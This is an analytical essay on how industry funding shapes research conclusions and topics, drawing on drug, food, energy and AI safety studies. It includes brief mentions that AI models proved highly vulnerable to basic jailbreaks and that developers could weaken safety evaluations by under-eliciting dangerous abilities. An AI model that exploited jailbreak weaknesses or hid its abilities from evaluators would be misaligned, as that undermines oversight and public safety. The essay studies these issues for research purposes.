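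The checks also cover only one published study at a time. Suppose a company runs ten sound trials, five of which are favourable, and publishes all five but only two of the rest. Then 71% of its published trials are favourable, compared with 50% for a university that gets the same results and publishes everything. The risk ratio is 1.4, slightly above Cochrane's, yet reviewers would find no fault in any individual trial. Katan lists similar practices in food research, including contracts that let the sponsor stop publication, but says there are few hard numbers on how often companies use them.

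AI developers have the same freedom in their evaluations. A developer can test its safeguard against the attacks it trained the model to resist, or make little effort to bring out a dangerous ability, and checking the statistics would not reveal either choice.

### How the categories change the answer

A larger survey of food research found a bigger gap, but the size of that gap depends heavily on which papers are counted. In *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* (2020), Sacks, Riesenberg and colleagues reviewed 1,461 articles published in ten leading nutrition journals in 2018. They found food industry involvement in 196 (13.4%) and compared these with a random sample of 196 others, matched by journal.

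| Main finding | With food industry involvement | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to the industry | 109 | 19 |
| Unfavourable | 13 | 12 |
| Mixed | 19 | 20 |
| Neutral | 5 | 28 |
| Not relevant to the industry | 50 | 117 |
| Total | 196 | 196 |

Favourable conclusions appear in 55.6% of industry-tied articles and 9.7% of independent ones, a risk ratio of 5.7. Part of this gap reflects topic rather than conclusions, because most of the independent articles weren't about anything the industry sells and so could hardly favour it. Among articles about something the industry sells, the shares are 75% and 24%, and the ratio falls to 3.1. If we count only articles with a clearly favourable or unfavourable finding, the shares are 89% and 61%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. The same data can therefore support a claim of a nearly sixfold difference or of one close to that in drug trials, depending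 on which articles are counted.

The coders also knew which papers had industry ties. One researcher helped to classify both the ties and the findings, and the coders had to know who "the food industry actor" was to judge whether a finding suited it. Sacks and colleagues think the differences are too large for misclassification to explain. That is probably true of the 5.7 but less clear for the 1.5. Lesser and colleagues avoided the problem by coding whether each finding was good for the drink before adding the sponsor.

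Sacks and colleagues found that favourable findings were more common when industry ties were closer, appearing in 66% of articles where the industry paid for the study or employed an author and in 35% of those with looser ties, such as donated products or funding for other work.

Neutral findings can matter more than favourable ones. Food Politics' *Industry funding analysis of the week* (2025), a post on the nutritionist Marion Nestle's blog, describes a review of 44 studies of meat and heart disease risk. The percentages it reports correspond to these counts:

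| Finding about meat | Tied to the meat industry | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral | 23 | 4 |
| Unfavourable | 0 | 11 |

If only good news counts as favourable, 6 of 29 industry-tied studies were favourable, compared with 0 of 15 independent ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If finding no harm also counts, the figures are 29 of 29 and 4 of 15, a risk ratio of nearly 4. The second definition makes more sense for a product that people suspect of being harmful, since its makers mainly need studies that find nothing wrong. Food Politics' *Meat industry* (2026) summarises a newer analysis of 500 meat studies, which found industry ties in 78 and reported that those were 16 times more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. That figure is also an odds ratio, so if 10% of the independent studies were favourable, about 65% of the tied ones were.

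Mandrioli and colleagues coded results and conclusions separately in 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Results were favourable in 3 of the 4 reviews funded by sweetener companies and 1 of the 23 without industry funding, a ratio of 17. Conclusions were favourable in all 4 company-funded reviews and 15 of the 23 without industry funding, a ratio of 1.5. The gap was smaller for conclusions largely because the researchers counted "the evidence is inconclusive" as favourable, and many independent reviews reached that conclusion. With only four company-funded reviews, neither ratio is precise.

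All four reviews paid for by competitors in the sugar and water industries reached unfavourable conclusions. Conclusions therefore followed the sponsor's interest in both directions, which general optimism among company-funded scientists wouldn't explain.

Favourable conclusions were also more common in reviews whose authors had financial ties to the food industry. They appeared in 18 of those 22 reviews and probably in 1 of the other 9. The abstract gives the second figure as 4 of 9, but the 4 is probably a misprint, because only 1 of 9 fits the reported risk ratio of 7.36 and the study's other totals.

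Not every analysis of food research finds a clear effect. Sacks and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis, which Bero co-wrote, as finding no significant difference in conclusions between industry-sponsored and other nutrition studies. The National Academies summary of Bero's talk cites the same work as evidence that sponsorship and authors' conflicts of interest are associated with favourable findings. Both descriptions could be fair if the meta-analysis estimated that sponsored studies reached more favourable conclusions, but too imprecisely to rule out chance.

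### Software that scores the tone of reports

Some researchers use software to judge how favourable a text is, because reading hundreds of papers is slow. In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (2022), the economists Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp scored 1,168,194 sentences from 26 university centres in the US, the UK and Canada. They used VADER, a program that looks up each word in a list of words scored as positive or negative and combines the scores into a number from −1 to 1.

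Three of the centres, at Columbia, MIT and Stanford, had prominent fossil fuel donors. Their reports were more positive about natural gas than about renewable energy, and about as positive about gas as reports by the American Gas Association, a trade group. The other 23 centres were more positive about solar and hydro power than about gas. The three centres' reports were also more positive in sentences that named their funders.

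The study is less precise than its sample of a million sentences makes it sound, because donors fund whole centres and only three centres were in the funded group. If those three differ from the rest in some other way, analysing more sentences won't correct for it. Some centres may also be in the wrong group. Gizmodo's *How Oil & Gas Funding Distorts Energy Research* notes that the three are the centres that disclosed large fossil fuel donations, and that others may have had donors they didn't name. Such hidden funding would tend to make the measured difference between funded and unfunded centres smaller than the real one.

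The most detailed criticism comes from Jason Bordoff, the founding director of the Columbia centre, and Geoffrey Heal, another Columbia professor. Bordoff's *Statement to Columbia Committee on Research Funding from Fossil Fuel Companies* puts oil and gas producers' share of the centre's revenue at roughly 15%. He therefore has a strong interest in the outcome, but readers can check most of the objections.

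VADER scores the overall sentiment of a sentence, which can differ from the sentence's sentiment towards a fuel it mentions. In *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) tested it on a sentence about people being happy to be rid of natural gas. VADER scored this at 0.735, which is strongly positive. They then asked ChatGPT for the sentiment towards gas in the 1,556 sentences from Columbia that mentioned it.

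| Sentiment | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

This is a serious flaw in the method. But Bordoff and Heal exaggerate when they call ChatGPT's result almost precisely the opposite of the original, since ChatGPT still rated more than twice as many sentences positive as negative. They also rescored only Columbia's sentences, while the study's claim is about differences between centres. If ChatGPT rated 10% of the other centres' sentences as positive, Columbia would still stand out.

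**About a third of the 1,556 items weren't sentences.** The software extracted text from PDF files, and these items were tables, page headers, references or two columns of text run together. VADER rated almost 80% of them as positive, including a note that an author directed the centre's work on gas markets. Removing them would lower the overall share of positive items only from 68% to about 62%.

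**The comparison centres study different subjects.** Columbia's centre covers geopolitics and markets as well as climate, while many of the others concentrate on sustainability. A report on pipeline diplomacy will discuss gas differently from one on emissions, regardless of who paid. Bordoff and Heal, in *Comments on Almond et al*, add that the study left out Harvard's Belfer Center, which covers similar subjects to Columbia's. The difference in subjects is probably their best objection, because better software couldn't fix it. But one of their examples, Columbia's writing on Russia's gas cuts after the invasion of Ukraine, doesn't work, because the main cuts came in 2022 and the study's reports end in 2020.

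According to Bordoff and Heal, the study's own data show the opposite pattern for oil, with the less fossil-funded centres writing about it more favourably than the fossil-funded ones. The less fossil-funded centres were also more positive about gas than about wind. Most of the donors earn more from oil than from gas, so if the fossil-funded centres simply wanted to please them, they should have favoured oil too. Almond and colleagues had a reason to focus on gas, because companies promoted it as a cleaner bridge to renewables and its role is more disputed. But a study that tests several fuels should give the results for all of them equal prominence.

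Bordoff and Heal also point out that the study doesn't claim to show that funding caused the difference. Almond and his co-authors don't appear to have published a reply to the criticism. A Columbia University (2026) committee heard from both Almond and Bordoff, who work at the same school. It declined to rule on the study's methods but said it illustrated the risk of bias, and recommended that the centre disclose its fossil fuel funding on its home page.

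The study's evidence that donors changed what Columbia wrote is therefore weak, as is the reply's evidence that they didn't. A better test would be to take random passages about gas from all the centres, match them by subject, remove the names and have people judge each one.

Scoring tone with word lists would work even worse for AI safety, where good results are often described in alarming words. "The safeguard blocked every attack" reports a success, but most lists count "attack" as negative. A language model would avoid this mistake, but most of the best models come from the companies under study, so their scores could be biased. Researchers who use ChatGPT to judge papers about OpenAI should repeat the work with another company's model and compare both sets of scores with those of human coders.

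### What counts as favourable in AI safety

The main studies of industry's role in AI research, such as those by Strauss and colleagues and by Gnewuch and colleagues, compare topics and citations. Comparing conclusions would require defining which findings favour a developer. The clearest examples are findings that the developer's own model is low-risk, that a safeguard works, or that a training method makes models behave better.

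Other findings are harder to classify. A finding that a model can hack into computers may delay its launch, but it also advertises the model's power. One report can also contain both an unfavourable finding about a model's abilities and a favourable one about its safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had added stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

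A workable coding rule would go like this:

1. **Code claims, not papers.** Each claim concerns one system and one question, such as whether a model helps novices make a weapon or whether a safeguard resists attack.
2. **Hide the names.** Someone removes the developer, model, authors and funder. Coders then guess the developer, and the study reports how often they were right.
3. **Code the results.** They are favourable if the measured risk is below a threshold set in advance or the safeguard meets its target, and unfavourable if not. They are inconclusive if the test was too small or weak to tell.
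4. **Code the conclusion separately,** from the summary alone. It is favourable if it describes the risk as low or the protection as adequate, unfavourable if it describes a serious problem, and mixed if it does both.
5. **Add the tie last.** A different person records whether the claim concerns the funder's own product, a rival's or neither, and whether the evaluator relied on the developer for access.

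The rule treats evidence of danger as unfavourable even when it might impress customers. Before anyone sees the data, a study could test this choice by asking people in different parts of the field how each type of finding would affect a developer.

### Two evaluations coded by the rule

In January 2024 OpenAI published an experiment on whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. It randomly assigned 50 biology experts and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, accuracy scores with GPT-4 were 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered at most a mild improvement.

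The UK safety institute's May 2024 report on five models is a useful second case because it contains several claims. The institute found that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and that several answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. In hacking tests, several models completed challenges meant for school pupils but struggled with those for university students.

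| Claim | Results | Conclusion | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 gives little help in planning a biological attack | Inconclusive | Favourable | Developer's own product |
| Models resist basic jailbreaks | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Access only |
| Models lack expert knowledge of chemistry and biology | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Access only |
| Models can't carry out advanced hacking | Favourable | Mixed | Access only |

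OpenAI's study shows why results and conclusions need separate codes. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment couldn't rule out a sizeable benefit, yet a hurried reader would come away reassured. The code for the conclusion is also debatable, because OpenAI said the result wasn't conclusive and called for more research. Under Lesser and colleagues' rule, which allows no negative statement in a favourable article, a strict coder might call the conclusion neutral. Under Mandrioli and colleagues' rule, an inconclusive finding would count as favourable. A study of industry influence should publish its figures under both rules.

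If the institute's report were given a single code, it would be "mixed", which would hide the clear failure on jailbreaks. The report refers to the models by code names, so it can help show whether government evaluators are harsher than developers in general, but not whether they go easy on a particular company.

The two evaluations tested different things, so their contrasting results aren't evidence of a funding effect. For a fair comparison, researchers would need many tests of the same ability, preferably in the same models. If 60% of independent evaluators' claims were favourable and the risk ratio was 1.3, as in drug trials, 78% of developers' claims would be favourable. Detecting that gap four times out of five would take roughly 100 statistically independent claims in each group. Conferences publish few papers of this kind, so most of the claims would have to come from system cards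 and evaluators' own reports.

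## Separating influence from the selection of like-minded researchers

Researchers with company ties study somewhat different topics from researchers without them, but this doesn't show that the ties changed anyone's work. Take a professor who studies training methods and has a grant from an AI developer. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Influence.** She planned to study how chatbots affect their users, and switched to training methods to get the grant.
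- **Selection.** She already studied training methods, and the developer chose her for that reason.
- **A third factor.** She is unusually good at running large experiments. This skill led her to training methods and also made companies want to work with her.

An industry funder may influence a researcher's choice of topic, or it may select a researcher who already shares its views. She would have chosen a different topic without the money only in the first case. But selection can still change a whole field if the money helps the chosen researchers do more.

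### How a company can tilt a field without changing anyone's mind

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, some cardiologists hoped that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard checked whether patients survived, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle checked for fewer irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks.

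Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate their drugs. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept their funding published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels. Their quick test became the standard, even in studies that companies didn't fund. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people or more.

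Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with companies, and several company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies biased the field without corrupting anyone. The companies could still have influenced researchers, though, because anyone who saw Winkle lose his contracts had a reason to avoid rigorous tests.

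Industrial selection can change what a field publishes without changing any researcher's topic or opinion. Suppose a field has 50 researchers who study topic A and 50 who study topic B, and each writes two papers a year. A company then funds 20 of the researchers who study A, and they double their output from 40 papers a year to 80. Topic A now accounts for 140 of the field's 240 papers, so its share has risen from 50% to 58%.

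| What the company does | Papers on A | Papers on B | A's share of all papers | A's share of papers without company money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Funds 20 people on A, who write no more than before | 100 | 100 | 50% | 37.5% |
| Funds 20 people on A, who double their output | 140 | 100 | 58% | 37.5% |
| Pays 8 people on B to switch to A | 116 | 84 | 58% | 54% |

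In the second and third rows, every company-funded paper is about A, compared with 37.5% of the others, so comparing funded papers with unfunded ones can't show whether the money changed the field. A has the same share of papers in the last two rows, but the number of papers on B falls only when researchers switch topics. Counting papers on the neglected topic over time is an easy first check on whether researchers are leaving it.

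Holman and Bruner also built a computer model of research over many years. In it, 20 researchers repeatedly give patients either a drug or nothing, whichever they think works better, and update their beliefs from their own and their colleagues' results. Patients recover 45% of the time with the drug and 50% without it, but researchers' methods differ and can make either option look better than it is. The researchers all follow the evidence honestly and ignore who pays them.

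The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose methods make the drug look at least three percentage points better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the newcomer who takes their place copies the methods of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one. For example, if 5 of the 20 researchers have company funding and everyone runs 75 trials, a newcomer has about a 25% chance of copying one of those five. If the company pays for another 100 trials by each of the five, the chance rises to 44%.

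In the simulations, company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts reduced the likelihood further. When everyone used the same methods, the company had nobody to favour, so selection didn't occur.

*Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) objects that the company in this model knows in advance what each researcher's methods will find. In the paper's own version, the company has to learn this from results, and it could still move the community to the wrong answer. Schöppl's *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning* also finds this threat plausible in a less simplified model.

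Simulations can show that industrial selection is possible, but not how common it is. AI safety seems to meet the conditions for it. Its researchers disagree about methods, productive researchers attract students and grants, and developers choose whom to support. An automated test of a chatbot may take an afternoon, while a study of how people fare after a year of using it takes at least a year. A developer that funds researchers who prefer the quick test will get many more papers for its money.

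### Accurate research that distracts

*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) explains that companies can also mislead the public by funding accurate research. In its example, you think there is a 50% chance that you have a cold and, independently, a 50% chance that the pollen count is high. You sneeze 80% of the time with either one alone, 90% with both, and 10% with neither. If you sneeze, the chance that you have a cold rises to 65%. If you then learn that the pollen count is high, it falls to 53%, because pollen could explain the sneeze.

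Coca-Cola's funding of exercise research could work the same way. Evidence that inactivity causes obesity gives people a reason to blame sugary drinks less, even if every study is sound. An AI developer could likewise draw attention away from the design of its product by funding good research on how users' own habits make them dependent on chatbots.

This kind of distraction doesn't require scientists to change topic. The sugar industry funded scientists who already suspected that dietary fat caused heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded scientists who already suspected sugar. Both groups were studying real questions. Readers go wrong when they see a lot of evidence about one cause and assume that researchers have studied the others as thoroughly.

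### Research designs that can tell the explanations apart

The most direct test is to follow researchers before and after their first company grant or job. This requires the date the support began and several years of each person's papers on either side of it, sorted by topic. Papers published in the first few months should be left out or counted separately, since work on them probably began before the support did.

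Topics also go in and out of fashion, so researchers may change direction for reasons unrelated to a grant. **Difference in differences** deals with this by subtracting the change among similar researchers who received no grant. Here is an invented example:

| Average share of a researcher's papers on topic A | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who got a first company grant | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
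| Similar researchers who didn't | 20% | 32% | +12 points |
| Difference | 10 points | 18 points | 8 points |

The estimated effect of the grant is 8 points. The funded researchers moved 20 points towards A, but 12 of those reflect a general move towards A. The 18-point difference in the "after" column also overstates the effect, because 10 of those points existed before anyone received money.

This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the grants. If companies look for people who are already moving towards A, part of the 8 points is due to selection. Plotting both groups over several earlier years can show whether the gap was already widening before the grants, which would be a warning sign. The method can be used with computer scientists' publication records. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026)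 lists, in a literature table, a study that applied it to 1,444 fellows of the ACM, the main professional society for computing.

**Matching** makes the groups more alike by pairing each funded researcher with an unfunded one who had similar topics, seniority, citations and university before the grant. It can't account for things nobody recorded, such as ambition. The most prominent researchers may also have no unfunded match if nearly all of them have ties, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in social media research. Because some ties are undisclosed, some of the researchers counted as unfunded will have company money.

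A **cut-off design** handles unrecorded differences better. If a funder scores applications out of 100 and pays for those that score at least 80, applicants who scored 79 and 80 should be similar in skill and interests. Researchers can then compare what the two groups study over the next few years. They need the scores of all applicants, including those rejected, and funders rarely publish these.

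This design misses changes that people make in order to apply. If all 200 applicants rewrite their plans to suit a company's call for proposals, the winners and losers may end up studying similar things, and the grants will seem to have had no effect. The result also applies only to borderline applicants, who may respond to funding differently from the top researchers companies compete for.

**Sudden gains or losses of funding** can help separate influence from selection when their cause is unrelated to the researchers' plans. *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2024), a set of lecture slides, describes two examples. Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health score grant applications, but the agency funds them by rank, so the funding rules can give an area of research a windfall. Some American states also add 25% to 100% to federal research grants for small companies, so a firm's total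 depends partly on its location. Both studies measured patents, but the same approach could measure changes of topic. It requires dated payments and a list of similar researchers whom the funding change didn't affect.

### Researchers with a company job and a university job

*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) compares papers by the same person in the same year. It uses 77,847 records of papers by 3,965 AI researchers who had held university and company posts at the same time, and measures how far each paper's authors were affiliated with companies. The comparison largely removes differences in talent, because a researcher is equally skilled in both jobs.

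At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations and other papers averaged 38, a gap of about 200%. When Yue compared papers by the same researcher in the same year, the gap was between 12% and 44%, depending on the statistical method. Yue attributes most of the original difference to companies hiring highly cited people. This is good evidence that selection, or a third factor such as skill, can account for most of a large difference between company and university papers.

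The topics differed too. A paper written entirely by company-affiliated authors was 6.8 percentage points more likely to be classed as computer science than one written entirely by university authors. It was 2.6 points less likely to be classed as medicine, which made up only about 5% of the sample, and 2.3 points less likely to be classed as biochemistry. Yue calls the change in topics "smoking gun" evidence that companies limit what researchers work on.

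A difference between a researcher's company papers and university papers is weaker evidence of company influence than it may seem, because people with two jobs can divide their projects between them. Joelle Pineau, who worked at both McGill University and Facebook, tended to do her healthcare research at McGill, so her Facebook papers would contain less medicine than her McGill papers even if Facebook had no effect on how much medical research she did overall. Yue's conversations with AI researchers suggest that they carefully control which projects belong to which employer, partly because they worry about company interference.

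The subject labels are also crude. They come from the journal or conference, so a paper on medical AI at a computing conference may not count as medicine. Yue accepts that his main citation result is a conditional correlation, not a measured effect, although his abstract says company involvement "leads to" more citations.

A follow-up could test for influence by studying the same people. Most of them held both posts in only one year, and their earlier papers would show what they studied before joining a company. If their total output on medicine fell after they joined, and similar colleagues' output didn't, that would be much better evidence that the company redirected them.

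### How much it costs to change a scientist's topic

Myers estimated how readily scientists change research topics for money. The NIH lets scientists propose almost anything, but it also sets aside money for topics it chooses. Myers compared each of these topics with scientists' previous work and looked at who applied. He also estimated how many rivals each scientist would expect, because more money attracts more competition, and ignoring this would make scientists seem less interested in money than they are.

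In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) concludes that getting scientists to change topic even slightly takes substantial funding. His lecture slides put the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that 10% more expected funding changes the similarity of a scientist's work to the target topic by about 1%. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which it describes as a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

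Scientists mostly applied for money to do what they were already doing. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that being in the top 1% for similarity to a topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

If AI researchers behave the same way, a developer that wants more work on a topic will usually find it cheaper to fund people who already study it. Selection would then be a more likely explanation than influence for why established researchers study the topics they do. But Myers also found that changes of direction persisted, so a company that persuades a researcher to switch topics may not have to keep paying.

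AI researchers may well be easier to redirect than biomedical scientists, since changing topics seldom requires them to rebuild a laboratory. Developers can also offer them a job or access to a model, which may be worth far more than a grant. Age and status probably matter too. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of scientists during the rise of deep learning, cites research suggesting that low-status scientists are more inclined to change direction when their field is in upheaval. Doctoral students have little earlier work to give up. A study of influence in AI safety should therefore report students and professors separately.

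### What surveys can add

Surveys can cover things that publication records leave out, such as which projects researchers abandoned, which grants they turned down, and why. They can distinguish a researcher who dropped a study because a company refused access from one who lost interest, even if the two have identical lists of papers.

But researchers may not notice outside influence on their own choices, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out. Others may notice but not want to admit it, and researchers who lost their funding and left the field are unlikely to receive the questionnaire. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* (McCambridge and Mialon, 2018) reviewed 161 publications containing alcohol researchers' views on the industry. Most expressed concern and some disagreed, but few studies had tested whether the concerns were justified.

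A survey would be more useful if it asked applicants for their research plans before a funder announced its call, then again after the results. Researchers could also offer people hypothetical grants with randomly varied topics, amounts and funder names. This would give a rough estimate of how much money it takes to get AI researchers to change topic, although people may turn down hypothetical money that they would accept if it were real.

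### Natural experiments in AI safety

Several events have changed who gets money or access in AI safety without anyone planning an experiment.

| Event | Useful comparison | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI offers $10 million in safety grants in December 2023 | Winners and similar rejected applicants, before and after | OpenAI may have picked people who were already moving towards its topics |
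| Fellowships such as MATS accept some applicants and narrowly reject others | The last people accepted and the first rejected | Mentors may choose on personal fit, so there may be no clear cut-off |
| DeepSeek releases its R1 model in January 2025, with its written reasoning visible | Outside researchers and company staff who already had such access | R1 also made reasoning models a more popular subject |
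| The crypto exchange FTX collapses in November 2022, and its foundation's grants stop | People who had already been paid and people still waiting | Other funders may have rescued the projects they liked best |
| Anthropic's shares begin trading in November 2026 | Groups whose donors hold many shares and groups whose donors hold few | Everyone saw the listing coming and could plan for it |

The R1 release is a good test of whether outsiders avoid some topics only because they lack access. If they do, their papers on monitoring a model's reasoning should have increased more than company papers did after the release. Since the release also raised interest in the subject, it would help to compare these increases with those for topics that became popular but didn't depend on R1.

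FTX's collapse is an unusually clean natural experiment because it had nothing to do with the quality of its grantees' research. FTX had invested in Anthropic but didn't develop AI itself, so researchers' responses to the collapse can be evidence of how they react to losing money, but not of what they do to please a developer. Too few people may also have been affected to detect anything but a large change.

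The Anthropic listing could become more informative over time because much philanthropic money may depend on the company's shares. Share prices move for many reasons unrelated to any grantee's work, so researchers could check whether groups with shareholding donors change topic or soften their criticism after a large fall in the price. But foundations often spread their spending over several years, so a brief fall may not affect grants.

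Loss of model access is harder to study. In March 2023, OpenAI gave only a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model many academics used in their research, but kept it available to researchers after they complained. Such a brief scare might not change anyone's topic, and a longer withdrawal would probably coincide with the release of a better model.

### Why selection matters even if nobody is biased

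Most rules about industry funding are meant to protect individual researchers' integrity, for example by requiring disclosure and guaranteeing the freedom to publish. Industrial selection can continue even when these rules work perfectly. In the field of 100 researchers, A's share of papers would still rise to 58% if everyone declared their funding and reported their results honestly.

Public funding can make matters worse. Suppose a government agency gives grants to the 20 most productive researchers in that field, and each grant pays for two more papers a year. All 20 would be researchers the company already funds, because those researchers write twice as many papers as anyone else. A's share would rise again, to 180 of 280 papers, or 64%. Holman and Bruner found the same problem in their model, where the public funder did much better when it ignored company-funded work and judged researchers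 on the rest.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could do this, since it would need to know which work companies had funded, and disclosures are unreliable. They suggest awarding some grants at random, which counteracted industrial selection in their simulations. In the field of 100, a lottery for the same 20 grants would give about half of them to people studying B, and A's share would be about 57%. That is better than 64% but barely reduces the original imbalance. Giving all 20 to people who study B would restore an even split, but the agency would need a good reason to think an even split was right.

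O'Connor and Freeborn suggest a public body that collects companies' money and decides which laboratories receive it. Companies then couldn't pick researchers for their methods. The UK's Alignment Project has some of these features. A company could still refuse to contribute if it disliked the results, so such a body would work better with compulsory or long-term contributions.

Selection can benefit the field when a developer needs its safeguards to work, because the developer then has a reason to fund more work by the researchers with the most reliable methods. The risk of harm is greatest when a cheap or flattering method competes with a slower one that is more likely to find a fault. Public funders could concentrate on the slower methods and use a lottery to choose among applicants who pass a quality check. Applicants who lose the lottery would then form the fair comparison group that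 studies of industry influence usually lack.
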